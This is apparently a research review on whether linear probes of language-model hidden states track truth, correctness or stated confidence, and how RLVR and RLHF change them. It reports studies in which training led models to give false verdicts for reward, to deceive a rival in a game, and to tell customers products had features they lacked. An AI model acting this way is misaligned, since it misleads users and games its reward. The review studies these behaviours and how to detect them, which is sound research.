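In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B through 13 RLVR checkpoints, from step 200 to step 2,600. They took GSM8K math problems that the model had solved, planted a mistake in an early step and let the model continue. To create the mistake, they added 3 to a number, swapped an operation or rescaled a result. At each checkpoint, they fitted a probe to detect the mistake from the hidden state at a later number that depended on it.

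First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probes did not improve. For the mistake of an added 3, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range slightly smaller than the margin of error on a single value. The ranges for the other two mistakes were 0.032 and 0.033. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR makes the model more likely to produce its best solutions without changing how it represents reasoning errors.

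They also trained a probe to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, to check that their method could detect change. Its AUROC was 0.93 at the final answer token but near chance at the reasoning tokens.

The study has no checkpoint from before RLVR, so it would miss any change in the first 200 steps or in the earlier training stages. It also gives little support to the claim that the model could already solve the problems. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is only three more problems out of 128 (from 121 to 124).

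The amount of data used to fit the probes affected AUROC more than the stage of training did. In a follow-up with about 208 repaired solutions instead of 174, AUROC at the same layer was about 0.10 higher, more than twice the range across all 13 checkpoints. AUROC at the best layer averaged 0.983, so RLVR could hardly have raised it further.

A planted mistake is also text that the model did not write, so the probe may detect an unexpected number rather than a mistake in the model's own reasoning. Bangera and Gupta suggest that a probe fitted before RLVR should work on later checkpoints, but they refitted theirs each time, so their results don't test this. The findings come from one small model whose accuracy improved by only 3.3 points.

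### How far a direction turns

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared the direction that separates 200 math problems from 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B and in a public third-party checkpoint trained from it with GRPO on GSM8K. This direction reflects the type of prompt, not truth. The two models' directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45 across the 28 layers, with a low of 0.17 near the middle. Probes fitted separately on each model still had an AUROC of 1.00.

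This contrast is less striking because the task is so easy. A classifier given only the words in the prompts had an AUROC of 0.991. Many directions can separate such different prompts, even within one model. In the original model, the difference of means and the weights of a logistic regression both separated the prompts almost perfectly, yet their cosine similarity was only about 0.73 at one layer. Some of the apparent change in direction may therefore arise because many directions separate the prompts well.

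Nabi did not test the old direction on the new model, and the cosine similarity between the old and new directions can't replace that test. In the example with four statements, a turn with a cosine of 0.45 would leave the frozen probe's AUROC at 1. If the second entries were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the same turn would lower the AUROC to 0.75.

### Facts stated in the prompt

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compares frozen and refitted probes. Each prompt contains a list of word pairs, some distracting text and then a question about which word was paired with another. The probe predicts the correct word from the hidden state at the end of the question. Because the pairs are new in every prompt, the probe measures what the model has kept from the prompt, not what it represents about the world.

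In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then leveled off through DPO and RLVR. The model's recall followed a similar pattern.

The longer reinforcement learning run uses a different model, the code version of OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero. Over 2,400 GRPO steps, its accuracy at recalling one of ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the paper reports no trend in refitted probe accuracy. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the drop in recall is about two standard errors, so it could partly be noise.

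In another comparison from the same kind of training, both probes got worse. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The refitted probe's decline is statistically significant (p = 0.012), which is hard to reconcile with the reported lack of a trend, though the two results may come from different test conditions.

Refitting recovered about half of the performance the frozen probe had lost, so the old direction fit the hidden states less well than before. The rest of the drop could mean that the model kept less information about the prompt, or that a linear probe could no longer decode that information as well. Training rewarded working code, so it did not directly favor keeping or discarding information about the word pairs.

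Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that refitting recovered most of the performance that frozen probes had lost. Tuning on privacy data did the most damage to probes for private information. If reinforcement learning works the same way, RLVR may especially disrupt probes for correctness.

### A model that always gives the same verdict

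A reward can also favor a false answer, which gives a clearer test of what a probe tracks. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) creates this situation with logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts, rules for deriving new facts, and a goal, and the model must decide whether the goal follows. It must answer DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. The starting model, which the paper calls the "base", is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after further SFT on such puzzles.

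An answer of DERIVABLE receives a reward of b even without a valid proof, while UNDERIVABLE receives r only if the list is right. Suppose b is 0.6, r is 0.62 and the model gets the list right 77% of the time. On a puzzle whose goal does not follow, the honest answer then receives 0.48 on average and the false one always receives 0.6. In a GRPO group with four answers of each kind, the false answers average 0.06 above the group mean and the honest ones 0.06 below it. Training therefore makes the false answer more likely, unless the model learns to write correct lists quickly enough for the honest answer to receive the higher average reward.

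In 10 runs on puzzles with proofs two levels deep, the model ended up answering DERIVABLE almost every time. In six of these runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded the honest verdict at random instead of checking the list. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a probe at the last token of the prompt, which they compared with probes refitted on the trained models.

| Runs | Honest answers when the goal doesn't follow | Refitted probe accuracy | Frozen probe accuracy | Frozen probe AUROC |
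|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, 10 collapsed runs | 0–1% | 97.5–98.8% | 50.8–72.5% | 0.92–0.99 |
| Two levels, honest runs | 68–100% | 97.5–99.6% | 91.2–99.6% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Three levels, 6 collapsed runs | 0–20% | 88.3–90.4% | 50.8–65.8% | 0.90–0.95 |

In the collapsed runs, the frozen probe still ranked most puzzles correctly, as its AUROC shows, but its accuracy was low because the scores had shifted upward. In the 10 collapsed runs with two-level proofs, puzzles whose goal does not follow scored between 2 and 13 on average, on the DERIVABLE side of the old cutoff at 0. Puzzles whose goal does follow averaged between 22 and 27.

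Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the model still represents the truth and is bluffing. Their result is better evidence than a probe's success on ordinary math, because here the reward favored the false verdict. A feature that tracked only the model's current verdict could not separate the two kinds of puzzle. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Nabi's finding as a reason to use a frozen probe as well as a refitted one. In their runs, training left the old direction largely intact.

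The probe may still be measuring the model's leaning toward one verdict. A model can answer DERIVABLE every time and still give that word a slightly lower probability when that answer is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis suggests that early training shifts this leaning by nearly the same amount on every puzzle, which would move the scores past the cutoff without changing their order. Comparing the probe with the probabilities of the two verdicts would help test this. In this task, the model can work out the truth from the prompt, so the result may not apply to facts about the world.

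### When refitting misleads

The frozen probe sometimes works when the refitted one fails. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave the rival a false answer in every test.

A probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. This doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth, because the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same on ally trials, so the training labels couldn't distinguish them. On rival trials they are opposites, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game calls for. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit perfectly, but it had about twice as many training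 examples and may have relied on a copy of the bit from the prompt.

Jayabahu then tested Llama 3.1 8B under 14 different instructions, without changing its weights. On rival trials, probes refitted for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on new ally trials. A difference between probes refitted at two checkpoints therefore doesn't by itself show that training changed what the model represents.

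The same problem can arise in RLVR when researchers refit a probe only on math problems, where the true answer and the rewarded one rarely differ.

### Correctness probes in reasoning traces

Correctness probes are easier to study in reasoning models because long reasoning often contains several answers to check. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They had another language model find and grade the answer in each part, then trained a small classifier on the hidden state at the end of each part. In many cases, the best classifier was linear.

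For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the harder MATH problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on MATH worked about as well on GSM8K, but its AUROC on the logic puzzles was only 0.63. On the AIME competition exam, the MATH probe ranked answers nearly as well as a probe trained on AIME problems (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.80), but it was less well calibrated (ECE 0.28 versus 0.10).

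Zhang and colleagues also probed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning, and found that the probe did much worse on MATH. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens a model's ability to check its own answers.

This comparison does not show an effect of RLVR, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned to reason by imitating another model. The amount of training data also differed. The reasoning model supplied 6,259 labeled parts, while the chat model supplied one answer per problem from at most 1,000 problems. The study also included QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, but did not include a checkpoint from before that training.

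Much of what a correctness probe detects may also be visible in the text the model writes. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard math problems. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was statistically reliable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had set in advance for a meaningful gain.

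The 8-billion-parameter model's probe was also poor at catching some kinds of failure. It rated wrong answers as probably right 81% of the time when one step had ruined an attempt that could have succeeded, compared with 47% when the attempt had remained recoverable throughout.

Reasoning training changes how often a model checks its work and backtracks, so it could improve a correctness probe just by making uncertainty more visible in the text. Researchers would need to run a text-only classifier alongside the probe at every checkpoint to measure what the hidden states add.

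## Comparing what the hidden states show with the confidence a model states

A correctness probe is useful only if it adds information beyond the confidence the model already expresses in its token probabilities or in words. A probe may separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does because the model represents more about its own accuracy than it reports, which is what researchers often conclude. It may also do so because the probe learned from labels the model did not have, or because stated confidence measures something other than accuracy.

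### Three scores for the same answers

The comparison goes as follows:

1. Have the model answer a set of questions, save the exact text of each answer and grade it.
2. Record the probability the model gave to the answer's tokens.
3. Record the hidden state at a fixed token, and score it with a probe fitted on other questions.
4. Show the model its own answer in a separate prompt and ask how confident it is.
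5. Compute ECE and AUROC for all three scores on the same answers.
6. Check what else each score predicts, such as whether the model keeps its answer when a user questions it.

The probe has an unfair advantage over token probability and stated confidence because it is trained on graded answers and they aren't. A fairer test is to fit a small classifier on those two scores using the same grades, then see whether adding the probe's score improves its predictions on new questions.

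The scores can move in different directions in the same conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked four measures of confidence as a user replied to a model's short answers. After one reply, ECE fell for stated confidence, rose for the probability of the answer text and hardly changed for P(True). Tran also fitted a probe on the first answers and kept it fixed. When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, 81 wrong trivia answers stayed wrong, but the probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions they covered. Tran concludes that the probe's score is associated with keeping an answer rather than with the answer being true. Part of the rise could be a general upward shift in scores on the second turn, and the pattern did not hold on new questions for four other models.

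### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for accuracy and stated confidence in the hidden states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In separate prompts, they asked for only an answer, only the model's confidence that it could answer correctly, or both. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

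To measure accuracy, they sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a linear probe to predict the share that were right. In the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with that share. A second linear probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer.

That is about what two random directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions. But two probes can have very different weights and still rank items in almost the same order, as the toy examples for truth probes showed, so a second test by Miao and Ungar is more convincing. They removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy from the hidden states and refitted the confidence probe, which kept 96–99% of its explained variance. When they instead removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence,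 the accuracy probe kept 72–96%. The two kinds of information therefore overlap little in this model.

However, the model is a base model, so when asked for a number it may continue the text with a typical one. That alone could make its stated confidence unrelated to its accuracy.

Miao and Ungar compared the accuracy and confidence directions under two prompts, this time computing each direction as a difference of means, for example between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. When the prompt asked only for a confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21. When it asked for an answer and a confidence together, the similarity was negative, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it.

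The design doesn't support that explanation. The joint prompt asks for the confidence first and the solution second, and the hidden states come from before the model writes either. The model hadn't started solving the problem, so the change must come from the wording of the request. The two extreme values also come from different layers, so the drop at any single layer may be smaller.

Miao and Ungar then steered the models by adding a direction for stated confidence to their hidden states. To find this direction, they attached different notes to the same question, such as one telling the model to assume it was likely wrong, and subtracted the low-confidence states from the high-confidence ones. Because the notes differed, the direction may partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

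They also applied directions from the base models to the matching instruct models, which is their only comparison between training stages. The table shows the average stated confidence, in percent, at the strongest settings.

| Instruct model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 | 63.2 | 90.2 |

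The base model's direction for stated confidence still controls that confidence after later training. The experiment didn't transfer the direction for accuracy, so it doesn't show that the accuracy signal also survives. Miao and Ungar nevertheless take the result as a sign that instruct models still have an accuracy signal and are overconfident because they fail to use it when stating their confidence.

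Finally, they used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model until it stated roughly that number. On the MATH problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The improvement shows that the probe's estimates were well calibrated and that steering can make a model repeat them. Because the probe was trained on graded answers, the improvement isn't evidence that the model could have produced those numbers unaided.

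### Confidence and commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence predicts what it does with its answer. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, in a separate prompt, it saw its answer again and either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or replaced it with "I don't know". The earlier prompts didn't mention this choice.

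Kumaran had four models answer two sets of multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran computed two AUROCs on the same answers, one for how well it separated committed from withheld answers and one for how well it separated right from wrong answers. The difference between the two AUROCs is the decision–truth gap.

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
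|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |

Four reasoning models gave a similar result on four question sets, some of them very hard. The gap for confidence labels was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. Token probability, which is a poor measure of confidence after written reasoning, was worse than the labels at ranking right answers above wrong ones in four of the seven combinations where it was available.

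Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence can predict commitment better than correctness, so a positive gap between the two AUROCs doesn't by itself show that confidence tracks something other than truth. Suppose a model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.9, and nine are right. It gives another ten a confidence of 0.6, and six are right. If it commits to the first ten and withholds the rest, its confidence predicts commitment with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, a gap of 0.30.

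Kumaran recognizes this problem and tries to solve it by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran also removed the part of token probability that stated confidence can predict, and that remainder predicted both commitment (0.63) and correctness (0.69). Stated confidence in these models therefore held almost no information about correctness that token probability lacked.

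It is less clear what the remainder is. Kumaran interprets it as a readiness to commit, separate from any estimate of truth. But it could also be random error in the model's estimate of its chance of being right. A model that overestimates this chance will state too much confidence and commit too readily, so the errors would predict commitment but not correctness, as in the data. The prompts may also make stated confidence and commitment more alike, because both show the model a finished answer to judge, whereas token probability is measured as the model answers.

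Similarly, an earlier paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), found that stated confidence helped predict when four models would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probability. However, stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence predicts whether it would give an answer to a user better than it predicts whether the answer is true. This commitment result bears on the difference between truth and assertability, because an answer the model would give is one it treats as fit to assert. However, the experiment measures only the model's decision and doesn't show whether people would accept the answer.

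Kumaran also fitted probes on Gemma 4 31B at the token right after its answer, before the commitment prompt appeared. A probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached about 0.66. The two directions were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. Before the answer, the AUROCs were only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness.

Some difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is expected. The hidden states could in principle determine the model's decision, since it depends entirely on the model's own computation, but whether an obscure answer is right depends on facts the model may never have learned. The steering test adds causal evidence. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence, removed the part it shared with the direction for token probability, and steered with the rest. Steering toward low confidence made the model withhold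 more answers.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could do so as it finishes an answer and retrieve the result later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for the second process, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer and then a request for its confidence. The important position was the line break right after the answer, where the model can't yet have processed the request.

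They ran the model on a high-confidence answer and replaced the hidden state at this line break with the one from a low-confidence answer. The model then stated lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence answers controlled for the disruption that any swap causes. The effect was largest around layer 26, and interventions at the token just before the confidence output worked only in later layers.

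They also blocked the flow of information between tokens. With a short prompt, stopping the last token from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the confidence ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%. The rating therefore depends partly on a result already stored at the line break, though other routes must contribute too. Several of the experiments also found confidence information in the tokens after the answer in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

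The stored result contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on these probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored result as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. On trivia questions, however, stated confidence was less accurate than the average log probability of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

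In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied why the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B state high confidence even when their answers are wrong. They replaced each wrong answer with the right one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and measured the change in the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. They then selected the cases where this preference fell sharply and traced which components had contributed to it.

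Most of the components behind the preference for high numbers were in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten recurred across question sets. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference. Zhao and colleagues then weakened the components' contribution while the models answered ordinary questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best setting lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama.

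For Llama, the setting with the lowest ECE did worse overall than a slightly weaker one, which had an ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The stronger setting brought average confidence closer to accuracy but removed some of the information about which answers were right.

In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the components respond to truth. They replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one, a plausible wrong one or an unrelated phrase of similar length. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model had answered "architect", and the replacements were "politician", "priest" and "board game". Confidence fell by nearly the same amount in each case (8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 on their scale). They conclude that the model's confidence depends on which answer it gave rather than on whether that answer is true.

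This result is partly due to how the cases were chosen. The model had answered all of these questions wrongly, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those where seeing the right answer lowered its confidence. If the model had never learned Feilden's occupation, it had no basis for preferring "politician" to "priest". In cases where the right answer raised its confidence, the top ten components identified by tracing were all different. The study therefore identifies a mechanism behind confident errors, but not everything that determines stated confidence.

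### Claims and beliefs before and after RLHF

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after RLHF. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for truth. In the main experiment, the model plays a shop assistant with a table of product features, and a customer asks about one feature. The table lists that feature as present, absent or unknown for the cheapest product. A second language model classifies what the assistant claimed.

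RLHF trained the assistant for immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often it claimed that the product had the feature.

| Information in the assistant's table | Llama 3 8B before | After | Llama 2 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

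To find out whether the model had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues also estimated its beliefs. They asked about the feature as a multiple-choice question and took the probability of the first token of the reply as the belief p. The claim y is 1 if the assistant asserts that the statement is true and 0 if it asserts that it is false. The Bullshit Index measures how weakly the two are related:

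index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs behind positive and negative claims, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are positive. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index near 1 means the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. A consistent liar and an honest speaker would both score near 0, because their claims depend closely on their beliefs.

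The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the truth but has become less committed to reporting it.

The index can also rise when a model's threshold for asserting a statement drops. Suppose its beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and it asserts the first two and denies the others. The correlation is 0.95 and the index 0.05. If it also asserts the third, the correlation falls to 0.73 and the index rises to 0.27, even though the model still asserts the three statements it believes most and denies the one it believes least. Since RLHF made positive claims much more common in all three conditions, a lower threshold probably accounts for some of the measured increase.

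The belief estimate is also an output, produced by the same network after the same training in reply to another prompt. RLHF can change how a model answers multiple-choice questions, and preference training often makes the token probabilities of those answers less calibrated. The index therefore measures disagreement between two kinds of output, a sales reply and a multiple-choice answer, and treating the multiple-choice answer as the model's belief is an assumption. Probing the hidden states for the feature while the model writes its sales reply would test more directly whether the information is still there. That test would still show only what the model had retained from the table in its prompt, not what it represents about the world.

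The paper uses "base" for the checkpoints before its own RLHF. Their sample replies read like those of a chat assistant, so the experiment probably measures the effect of extra preference training on models that had already been tuned.

### Whether probes find more than the outputs show

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) questioned the idea that a model "lies" whenever a probe is more accurate than the model's output. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which had only been pretrained, on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). The table gives the accuracy for GPT-J.

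| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer probabilities | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Linear probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate than the model's output on all three datasets, but cases where both were confident and disagreed were common only on CREAK. In many of the other disagreements, the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe's probability was close to 50%. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute much of the probe's advantage to better calibration on uncertain questions.

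Calibration can affect accuracy here because the errors include a bias toward one answer as well as errors of scale. If a model gives "true" too much probability on every question, lowering that probability by a constant amount changes some of its answers. A probe trained on labeled examples learns to make such corrections. The model's near-chance accuracy on CREAK may come from such a bias, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would change the result.

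Averaging the two methods worked better than using the probe alone, so the outputs contained information that the probe missed. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on labeled questions, its answers became more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore come from training the probe on labeled data.

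Kumaran's results for Gemma 4 support this view. The correctness probe had an AUROC of about 0.66, almost the same as that of a classifier that combined token probability with the two kinds of stated confidence. When labels were also used to train a classifier on the outputs, the hidden states added almost no information about correctness.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from that for right ones, using only 50 labeled questions. The resulting direction detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log probability. On TruthfulQA, choosing the answer that scored highest along such a direction was 72–81% accurate, compared with 29–40% for choosing the most probable answer.

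This comparison again gives labels to only one side. The large gain on TruthfulQA also required examples from TruthfulQA, because a direction learned from science questions didn't transfer. In two of the models, the directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were nearly orthogonal. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that models represent several kinds of correctness separately. The TruthfulQA direction could instead reflect the wording of the dataset's correct answers, since many of them deny a popular belief.

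There is good evidence that a probe can beat a model's unadjusted confidence, but much less that it beats the model's outputs after they have been adjusted using the same labels the probe was trained on.

### Which results compare training stages

Only three of these studies compare anything across training stages.

| Study | Models | What it compares across stages |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Base and instruct | The effect of the base model's direction for stated confidence |
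| Liang and colleagues | Before and after RLHF | Claims and multiple-choice answers, without hidden states |
| Kumaran | Finished chat and reasoning models | Nothing |
| Kumaran and colleagues, on how models compute confidence | Finished chat models and one reasoning model | Nothing |
| Zhao and colleagues | Instruct | Nothing |
| Tran | Finished chat models | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | Pretrained, with one fine-tuned for comparison | The fine-tuned model's accuracy with that of a probe on the pretrained model |
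| Armstrong and colleagues | One version of each model | Nothing |

Comparing Kumaran's two groups of models can't show what reasoning training does, because the groups mostly contain different models. Qwen3 235B is in both, with its reasoning switched off in one and on in the other, but that changes how the model runs, not how it was trained.

Preference training is a plausible cause of the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues propose testing this by comparing pretrained, SFT and RLHF checkpoints. Miao and Ungar's results suggest that it can't be the only cause, since they found stated confidence and accuracy almost unrelated in a base model. Whether later training widens the mismatch is still unknown, because none of these studies measured a probe score, token probability and stated confidence for the same answers at successive checkpoints.

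## Testing whether a feature tracks truth or what people would say

Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements, half of them true. People would reject 25 of the true statements and accept 25 of the false ones, so truth and assertability agree on the other 950. A detector that responds only to assertability gets those 950 right and the other 50 wrong, so it scores 95% as a truth probe. A real truth probe that makes random mistakes on 5% of the statements also scores 95%.

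The truth probe and the assertability detector differ only on the 50 exceptions, where the probe gets about 47 right and the detector gets none. Another 10,000 statements about cities would make the overall score more precise but wouldn't help tell the two apart. Errors in the answer key make them even harder to distinguish. If the key marks 10 of the 25 accepted falsehoods as true, the detector's score rises to 96% and a perfect truth probe's falls to 99%.

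### What calibration, decoding and transfer leave out

A model that predicts what people would say can be well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't show that a model has beliefs about the facts. Researchers can elicit people's beliefs by paying them for forecasts according to a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this fails for language models, which can't receive the payment and may not care about it. Training a model with a Brier-score reward changes the model until its stated confidence fits the answer key, so it doesn't reveal a belief the model already had.

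A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes training a probe as estimating mutual information, or how much the hidden state reduces uncertainty about a property. Later layers may not use that information. Ying and colleagues found a possible example when they steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the difference in log probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement raised this difference in favor of the right answer by 0.05 on average, while steering along a direction that separated true from false across many kinds of statement lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the odds by 5% to 7%, and one steering experiment can't rule out that the model uses the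 general direction in some other way.

When a frozen probe keeps working on a later checkpoint, the direction has survived, but it could track either truth or what people would say. What it tracks could also have changed. Suppose a feature tracks truth in the base model, and preference training makes it track the judges' approval instead. If truth and approval differ on 20 of 1,000 test statements, a perfect frozen probe loses only 2 points of accuracy. Du and colleagues measured a loss of 2.3 points on one of their datasets and reasonably treated it as small. A probe that stops working doesn't prove that the earlier model had no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that a model's beliefs stay stable while its weights change.

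A model can lose calibration without losing knowledge, since adjusting a single temperature parameter can sometimes restore calibration. To argue that the model has lost knowledge, researchers would need to find that its confidence is worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, that refitted probes fail at several layers and tokens, and that the model also fails at tasks that depend on the fact.

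### Standards for a belief-like feature

Levinstein and Herrmann objected to early truth probes on empirical and conceptual grounds. For the empirical objection, they tested probes trained on labeled facts without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The drop occurred even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper, reports that the tests used LLaMA 30B.

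Adding negations to the training data is easy, but it doesn't answer the conceptual objection that properties such as common belief also fit the data.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs, since a model might track truth because that helps it predict text. They are replying to some skeptics who argue that a model can't believe anything because all it does is predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that a system's goal doesn't settle how it reaches that goal. Natural selection favored reproduction, for example, and people track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce.

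In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards for a belief-like feature, and a feature can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Could an assertability feature meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The feature is mostly right on facts the model should know | Yes, if people accept those facts |
| Coherence | Its ratings fit together logically and survive rewording | Largely |
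| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Yes |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Partly, since it helps to predict what people write |

The accuracy standard requires settled, unambiguous facts, which are mostly facts that informed people already accept. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" because there is no agreed answer key for them. Their test sets therefore leave out many of the cases where truth and acceptance might differ.

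A coherence test with combined sentences can detect a feature that tracks the majority's verdict, but not one that tracks the share of people who accept each sentence. Suppose one person accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. The majority accepts A and accepts B but rejects "A and B", which is inconsistent. The shares are 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for "A and B", which obey the laws of probability. Such shares always obey these laws if each person's opinions are complete and consistent.

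So an assertability feature could do fairly well on all four standards if the accuracy test includes few statements on which truth and acceptance differ.

### Carrying information and having a function

A feature inside a language model can carry information about truth without having the function of indicating it. Similarly, a smoke alarm's sound carries information about both house fires and burnt toast, because both set it off. Its function is to indicate fire, so it gives a false alarm when it goes off for toast. In the example with 1,000 statements, knowing whether people would accept a statement provides 0.71 bits of information, of a possible 1 bit, about whether it is true.

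Whether a score is a mistake depends on the feature's function. For example, a high score for the myth that dyslexic people see letters backwards is an error if the feature's function is to indicate truth, but correct if its function is to indicate what people accept.

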